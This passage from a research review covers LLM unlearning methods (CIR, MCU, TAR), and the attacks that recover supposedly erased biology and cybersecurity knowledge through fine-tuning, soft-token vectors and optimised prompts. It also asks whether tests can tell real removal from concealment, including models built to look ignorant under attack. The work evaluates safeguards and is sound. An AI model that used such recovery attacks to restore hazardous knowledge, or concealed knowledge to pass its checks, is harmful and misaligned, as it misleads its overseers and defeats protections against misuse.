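$P_a$ and $P_g$ delete the average vector and the directions in which the vectors vary most, found by principal component analysis. What remains should be specific to the fact being unlearned. Sondej and Yang delete 24 such directions from the inputs and 36 from the gradients. They also use a loss called MLP breaking, which pushes the outputs of the MLP layers away from their original values. These layers are thought to store most of the model's facts.

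They tested their explanation on 50 unlearning runs using variants of CIR. They marked the point in each run where the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then retrained the model on other facts. The retraining reversed much of the unlearning done after that point but none of the unlearning done before it. This suggests that damage to general abilities makes unlearning reversible, at least for this family of methods.

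Sondej and Yang report that, measured after retraining, CIR lowered biology accuracy 80 times as much as circuit breaking, their best baseline. Accuracy on these questions can fall only about 40 points before it reaches chance, so circuit breaking must have lowered it by about half a point or less. The ratio is large mainly because circuit breaking had little effect, which makes the scores after retraining more informative.

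### Changing the minor directions

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* builds on CIR with a method called minor component unlearning (MCU). A few main directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations. Retraining often reverses more than 90% of the changes that ordinary unlearning makes along these directions, while changes along the minor directions last longer.

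A simplified mathematical analysis in the paper suggests why. If the activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along direction $k$, the share of the change that $T_r$ steps of retraining reverse is roughly

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose that 30 steps reverse 95% of the change along one direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 30 steps reverse only about 3%. The paper adds that minor directions mostly carry details specific to one piece of text, so other texts give the attacker little help in restoring them.

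MCU removes the main directions from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mostly on the minor ones. CIR filters the changes to the weights instead, so a developer can use the two together. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores after the attacker trained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The original model scored 57.6% in cybersecurity and 64.0% in biology.

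| Method | Cybersecurity before retraining | Cybersecurity after | Biology before retraining | Biology after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and sharpness-aware hardening | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |

With CIR and MCU together, the recovery ratio is 20% in cybersecurity and 4% in biology. General knowledge barely declined (MMLU fell from 65.1% to about 64.6%), so damage to the model can't explain the low scores, though it might for TAR. Most of the effect comes from CIR. Without it, adding MCU to MLP breaking lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 55.8% to 52.0%.

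When the researchers compared versions with nearly the same accuracy before the attack, MCU still lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9% to 32.6% in cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% in biology, so its extra benefit doesn't seem to come only from a different starting score. Removing random directions instead of the main ones gave no such benefit. MCU also helped on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

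The last row of the table is the most relevant to hardening. Sharpness-aware training had almost no effect on NPO in cybersecurity, but adding it to CIR gave the lowest score in that subject, better than MCU. In biology it made CIR slightly worse. Hardening may work better when the underlying method already avoids shared knowledge, but one good result in two subjects is weak evidence.

The differences between the bottom rows are also uncertain because the tests were small. The filtered sets contain 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, so testing on a fifth of each leaves about 41 and 29. A right-or-wrong score near 30% on 29 questions would have a standard error of about eight points. Averaging probabilities and comparing methods on the same questions should reduce the noise, but a gap of three points still means little. The gap between 58.8% and 26.4% is far too large to be noise.

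### Whether these methods faced unfamiliar attacks

Neither method was tested against a strictly held-out attack. Sondej and Yang held back most of their questions for the final comparison, but they chose CIR's settings by how well it withstood fine-tuning and then tested it with fine-tuning. MCU's main setting, the number of directions to remove, was also chosen by searching for low accuracy after the same kind of retraining. In cybersecurity this choice hardly mattered, since accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.3% for every number of directions shown. In biology, removing only two directions left accuracy at 36.7%, worse than CIR alone, but removing four to 32 brought it to between 24.2% and 26.4%.

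The MCU researchers also tried an attack designed for their method. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one until its internal activations match the original's on the facts in $T$. After this attack, MCU with CIR scored 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. An attacker who already had the original model would not need this attack, but it is a reasonable stress test. Although the researchers call it strictly stronger than ordinary retraining, it recovered less from MCU in cybersecurity than ordinary retraining did, so MCU's resistance to it adds only a little evidence of robustness.

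MCU has not been tested against jailbreaks or against quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision and can accidentally bring back forgotten knowledge. Its results are therefore evidence of robustness to only one class of attack.

These comparisons lack a control model that was never trained on the facts, but this matters less when the scores are so low. A control that knew nothing would still get about 25% by guessing, and it might do better after learning from $T$ how such questions work. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining helped, compared with 14% of the others. Some of the apparent recovery is probably better guessing. A biology score of 26.4% is about what I would expect from a model that had lost the facts.

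### Separate blocks for separate facts

Deeb and Roger warn that their test may miss knowledge if unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts would then not uncover the others. This concern applies especially to CIR and MCU, which are designed to change what is specific to each fact and leave the shared parts alone.

In the earlier toy model, one gate blocked all 100 facts. If each fact has its own gate instead, moving every gate from 1 to −1 changes the weights by $\sqrt{100\times 2^2}=20$, still less than the 30 needed to erase the facts. An attacker who trains on 80 facts opens their 80 gates and leaves the other 20 shut. A test on those 20 facts would show no recovery, even though they were still in the weights at full strength.

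Deeb and Roger tried to make a model hide knowledge it still held. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the information. To encourage the model to hide those particular birthdays, they also trained it to keep others from the same list. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the ones it was trained to keep. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the other unlearned ones back to 83%.

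So the test can uncover at least some selective hiding. But the model in this experiment was trained with gradient difference, which does nothing to avoid shared patterns, and a shared mechanism may have hidden the birthdays. Deeb and Roger are unsure how far the result applies to more natural cases. Nobody has shown that the test would uncover facts hidden by a method like CIR, which removes the shared patterns from its updates.

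The size of the target also matters. Sondej and Yang's forget set consists of three sentences written for each test question, so they unlearned the tested facts directly instead of unlearning virology or computer security from research papers. They say real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. CIR's success is therefore consistent with isolated facts being easier to erase than whole subjects, and it leaves open whether the method would work on a whole subject.

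They also checked whether an ordinary update that unlearns the capital of France in English would unlearn it in other languages. The effect was 54% as strong in German as in English and 48% as strong in Spanish, where the sentence has similar words, but only 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. CIR's filtered updates may behave differently. If they don't, a model could fail to recover the answer in every English retraining test and still give it in Portuguese.

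## Whether the tests can tell removal from concealment

CIR and MCU were tuned against the same kind of attack later used to test them. Much of the field works this way, and it runs into Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A low score after an attack is good evidence of removal only if nobody tuned the method to lower that score.

Unlearning researchers optimise for their own tests in two ways, which can make concealment look like removal. They train a defence on the same attack that is later used to test it, and they try many versions of a method and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Testers can also make the opposite error, when an attack is so powerful that it supplies the answer itself and they count this as recovered knowledge.

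### Training on the test

TAR withstood fine-tuning on harmless and then hazardous text only after its developers had added that sequence to its training. Before then, the same attack restored most of the lost biology score. The low score after the addition is a fair measure of protection against this attack, but it gives little idea of what an unfamiliar one would recover. The earlier result is better evidence of that.

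Something similar happens without hardening. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught nine small language models made-up facts, divided into a forget set and a retain set, with five training runs for each model. For each run, they also trained a control on the same text without the forget set. They used several unhardened methods to produce 820 unlearned models.

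A common way to grade unlearning is to compare the unlearned model's predictions with those of a control model that never learned the facts. Yang and Yeung found that this works badly when the test uses the same wording as the unlearning. Among models that matched the control on that wording, the loss on paraphrases of the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than the control's, a factor of about 17 in probability. Gradient ascent, NPO and a related method mostly suppressed particular sentences, and 77–87% of the models they produced failed a test that used other wordings to check for surviving knowledge.

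In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model was asked which language an author called Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Unlearning cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's reply still contained the word "English". Both measures cover the whole sentence, while the fact to be forgotten is one word of it. English is an easy guess, so the reply doesn't prove that the model remembered the fact, but a developer who checked only those two numbers would have missed that the word was still there.

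### Choosing the best of many versions

Choosing by score can mislead even when nobody trains on the test. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a hardened method that are all equally good, and that the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best version will therefore look better than average by

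$$1.87\times 5\approx 9.3\ \text{points}.$$

A held-out attack brings fresh noise, so the chosen version's expected advantage there is zero.

Noise of 5 points is realistic because results vary between training runs. In Sheshadri and colleagues' retraining test, the standard errors for the RMU models were above 5 points even after averaging three runs. The choice of questions adds a standard error of only about 1.3 points on a benchmark as large as the WMDP biology section.

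Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the best scorer does improve robustness, but by less than the measured margin. Suppose the versions' true robustness to the tested attack also has a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner will then look about 13 points better than average, and half of that margin will be real. If robustness to a held-out attack varies as much but correlates at only 0.5 with robustness to the tested one, the winner's expected advantage against the held-out attack is about 3 points. A published margin over a baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how many versions the researchers tried.

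The way developers choose between models may also favour concealment. When two versions do equally well under attack, a developer will prefer the one that does less damage to general knowledge, and blocking access to intact knowledge may well do less damage than erasing it. Shone and Dunlap's doubt that real erasure would score well on current tests is consistent with this. Yang and Yeung provide direct evidence from 15 of their 45 runs, in which they examined the unlearned models that came out best on the common comparison with the control. On paraphrased facts, these models were on average 5.17 nats away from the control, so the usual selection method had favoured models that still knew the facts.

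Barez and colleagues warn that focusing too much on some measures leads people to neglect other ways unlearning can fail in practice. The best protection is to set aside whole classes of attack before development begins and run them once, on the final version. Yang and Yeung did this with question wordings, holding one set back until a single final test.

### Attacks that supply the answer

A strong enough attack can draw the right answer from a model that never knew it, so strengthening the attack does not necessarily fix a weak test. Language models turn each token of a prompt into a vector, and a soft-token attack optimises such vectors directly instead of choosing words. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* added optimised vectors to questions about TOFU's fictitious authors until the model produced the exact answer. On Llama-2-7B, this took an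 average of 3.07 vectors for a model that had never seen the authors' biographies and 2.95 for one trained on them. After seven kinds of unlearning, none of them hardened, the averages were between 3.06 and 3.40.

The never-trained model shows that the attack provides almost no evidence of what a model knows. An auditor who attacked only the unlearned models would have wrongly concluded that all seven methods had failed. The researchers also made models output random characters, which no model can have memorised. One vector was enough to produce a string of 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

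A rough calculation shows why this is possible. A string of 150 characters, each drawn at random from 94 symbols, contains about 980 bits of information. One vector in these models has 4,096 entries, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each. The vector has ample room to encode the string, and the attacker knows from the start which string to produce. Ren and colleagues therefore treat such recoveries as false positives.

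This doesn't show that the unlearning methods remove knowledge, and most of them fail against much weaker attacks. The number of vectors also varied so much between questions that a modest difference between models could have gone undetected. But the warning matters especially for hardened models, because soft tokens closely resemble the latent perturbations used in hardening.

Text made of ordinary tokens may also supply the answers it is meant to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined the optimised text that Łucki and colleagues had used to raise an RMU model's biology score to about 54%. The text was 100 tokens long, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it could carry about 1,500 bits. Spelling out 55% of the answers to 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits. However, this shows only that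 the text had room for the answers. Łucki and colleagues had optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which can't have supplied the answers to all the others.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a way such answers could get into a prompt. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that model and seven of the questions to optimise a string. When they put the string in front of the questions for the original model, which had not been trained on them, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. The string may instead have helped a weak model use what it already knew, or pick up clues such as the length of the answers. Either way, accuracy rose 14 points in a model that had never gone through unlearning, and a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have called it recovery.

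Fine-tuning can mislead in the same way. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions made from TOFU. It then did much better on other TOFU questions, although it had never learned the answers. TOFU evidently contains patterns that help a model guess, so a rise in accuracy after training on its retain set isn't enough to show that forgotten facts came back.

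### The effect of the answer format

With the optimised text, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy on the biology questions when they counted the letter with the highest probability, but only 26.3%, little better than without the attack, when they checked what the model wrote. Similarly, fine-tuning restored the original model's accuracy when they scored the letters, but not when they scored the text of each answer, especially after NPO. Shone and Dunlap found the reverse in models that failed when scored by letter but still gave the correct text the highest probability, so neither format is reliably the stricter test.

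The answer format can even change which unlearning method looks better. Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would make a model give the right answer. When the model had to write the answer in full, the search succeeded less often on the RMU model than on the original model, but tended to succeed more often on the NPO model than on the original. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, both methods lowered the success rate slightly. They recommend that researchers report results across formats and give each attack an "injection budget", a limit on how much information it may add.

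Reading a model's answers also helps show whether a rise in accuracy reflects recovered knowledge. The forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes fine-tuning six unlearned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. WMDP accuracy rose in five of them. Mathematics problems can't teach biology, so the rise would be strong evidence of concealment if the recovered answers were genuine, but fewer than half of those the researchers read seemed to be.

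### Testing the tests

A never-trained control shows a test's false positive rate, but measuring its false negative rate requires a model known to be concealing knowledge. Yang and Yeung built several. The simplest had learned all the facts, but a fixed penalty of 10 was applied to the scores of words in the answers it was supposed to forget. The penalty didn't change the weights, so the model still had all the knowledge.

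Their main test compares a model's loss on the forgotten facts with its loss on similar facts that it never learned. It rejected the model that knew everything in all 45 runs and accepted the control in 44. But it also accepted the penalised model in 28 runs, because it detects only signs of too much knowledge, and the penalty made the model appear to have less knowledge than the control. Additional tests on the model's outputs caught most of these cases but missed 12, in which the penalty happened to put the forgotten answers at about the control's level.

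Yang and Yeung conclude that tests of outputs alone can't certify removal against deliberate deception. Detecting concealment in the penalised model requires either relearning, which would restore the answers at once, or inspecting the model's internals. Hardening rewards a model for looking ignorant under attack, even though it isn't meant to deceive anyone, so the penalised model is a reasonable warning that hardening may also conceal knowledge.

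The study also shows how easily a test can be badly calibrated. Yang and Yeung first set fixed limits for damage to the retained facts and for how closely a model returned to its original state after relearning. Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models met every requirement, but the never-trained control met them in only one of 45 runs. Retraining the control several times on the same data also commonly shifted its losses on individual facts by almost one nat, and by nearly three in the noisiest model family, so a sound comparison needs several controls.

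A test that uses too few facts can fail to detect retained knowledge, however strong the attack. With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, even the most extreme ranking has a 1 in 70 probability of occurring by chance. After correcting for 20 candidate models, Yang and Yeung needed a probability below 1 in 400 to reject a model, so the test would have passed every model regardless of the knowledge it retained. Using sixteen comparison facts lowered the smallest possible probability to 1 in 4,845, and the test then rejected 498 of the 820 models.

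### Removal as a matter of attacker cost

Because removal is hard to prove, some researchers prefer to ask how hard it would be for an attacker to recover the knowledge. Ren and colleagues argue that practitioners should choose whatever meets their practical requirements, and that suppression can even take priority over removal if it meets them. Barez and colleagues point out that the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while the available checks give only degrees of confidence.

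The best argument for this view starts from the never-trained control, which isn't safe from a determined attacker either, since enough training will teach it the subject. Let $C_0(p)$ be the cost of bringing the control to accuracy $p$, and $C_U(p)$ the cost of doing the same to the unlearned model. The natural measure of unlearning is then

$$R(p)=\frac{C_U(p)}{C_0(p)}.$$

If the unlearned model needs 20 steps of training and the control needs 2,000, $R$ is 0.01. If $R$ is 1, the attacker gains nothing from the old knowledge, so it makes no practical difference whether some trace of it survives. Even removal wouldn't stop an attacker who can do $C_0$ of training. A method that raises $R$ from 0.01 to 0.5 makes attacks take fifty times as much training, but under a strict definition both results would count as concealment.

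The objection is that nobody can measure $C_U$. Testers can measure only the effort required by the easiest attack they know, and the true minimum may be far lower. With RMU, for example, training on a few examples from its retain set undid nearly all of the unlearning. An estimate based on ordinary prompts would have greatly overstated the effort needed to recover the knowledge.

No attack can recover facts from the control, because they aren't in its weights. Teaching it those facts gets easier only as training in general gets more efficient. So removal and concealment do differ in kind in one respect, because a single discovery can make concealed knowledge recoverable with almost no effort. Cryptographers face a similar uncertainty about most ciphers, but they rely on a cipher only after years of public attempts to break it, and hardened models have had far less scrutiny.

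How much this matters depends on who has the weights. The developer of a closed model can respond to a new attack by changing the model or blocking the prompts, so its measured resistance to attack only has to hold until the next update. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can't update the copies other people have downloaded. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* grades defences by the attacker's access, from queries alone to a full copy of the model. It accepts suppression as enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but for hazardous knowledge it requires the model to be equivalent to one retrained without that knowledge. None of the families of methods it reviews meets that standard.

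### An experiment that would separate the positions

A decisive experiment would start by pretraining the same model twice on the same text, except that one run leaves out a large set of invented facts. The facts should be random, such as the birth years of imaginary scientists, so that nobody can infer one from another. They should also be spread through the pretraining text, because facts learned in later fine-tuning seem easier to remove. TOFU would be a poor choice. Yang and Yeung found that a model retrained without the forgotten authors still predicted the answers about them far better than answers to new questions, because the style of the answers makes them much easier to predict.

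Researchers would unlearn the facts from the model that learned them in three ways: without hardening, with hardening against latent perturbations, and with hardening against fine-tuning. They would also apply each hardening procedure to the model that was never trained on the facts. Otherwise, a model that is merely hard to train, as TAR's seems to be, would look like one that had lost the facts. They would measure how much the tests miss by running them on models with planted concealment, like the penalised one.

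The researchers would test each hardened version with classes of attack that were not used to train or tune it. As in Deeb and Roger's design, the attackers could develop their methods on half of the facts and would be scored only on the other half. They would keep each attack within an injection budget and also run it on the controls. For each class of attack, the researchers would plot accuracy against the total resources the attacker used, including those used in failed attempts. With 1,000 four-choice questions, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of six or seven points from the control would be hard to attribute to the choice of questions.

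The positions predict different curves.

| Position | Plain version | Hardened version, familiar attacks | Hardened version, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening removes knowledge | Rises above the control at low cost | Stays level with the control | Stays level with the control at every cost |
| Hardening trains concealment | Rises above the control at low cost | Stays level with the control | Rises above the control, in some class about as cheaply as the plain version |
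| Only weights that never held the knowledge are free of it | Rises above the control at low cost | May stay level with the control | Rises above the control in at least one class |
| Removal is a matter of cost | Rises above the control at low cost | Rises above the control at a higher cost | Rises above the control, at a higher cost than the plain version in most classes |

The concealment position and the third position make similar predictions for hardened models, so the experiment would need two more versions to separate them. One would use an unhardened method such as CIR, and the other would be a new network trained only on an unlearned model's outputs. The third position predicts that the CIR version will also rise above the control and that the new network will stay close to the control. If the CIR version stayed level with the control while the hardened ones rose, the cause would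 be hardening rather than the history of the weights.

The attacker-cost view would be much weaker if the order of the curves changed from one class of attack to the next. A developer could then no longer use the effort measured for one attack to predict the effort needed for another, which is the main practical use of such a measure.

Tests should also vary the number of facts targeted, since the toy model suggests that hardening is more likely to erase a few facts than many. Hardening might remove the knowledge when the target is ten facts but conceal it when the target is ten thousand. The first two positions would then each be right about a different target.

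Even if the hardened versions matched their controls on every test, an untried attack might still succeed. How much weight to give the result would depend on how well the tests detected hidden knowledge in the planted models. If they detected it in 19 out of 20, and never flagged a model that lacked the facts, a pass would raise the probability of removal from 50% to about 95%. This assumes hardening hides knowledge no better than the researchers' planted blocks do, which may be too optimistic.

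Yang and Yeung's study comes closest to this design, but it included no hardened methods, and its models learned the facts through extra training after pretraining. Starting from O'Brien and colleagues' models would take less compute, because they already include filtered versions and one hardened against latent perturbations. Researchers could add a version hardened with TAR, and also apply TAR to a filtered model, without pretraining anything from scratch. The biology questions would be the weak point, since a model can guess some of the answers without having learned them.
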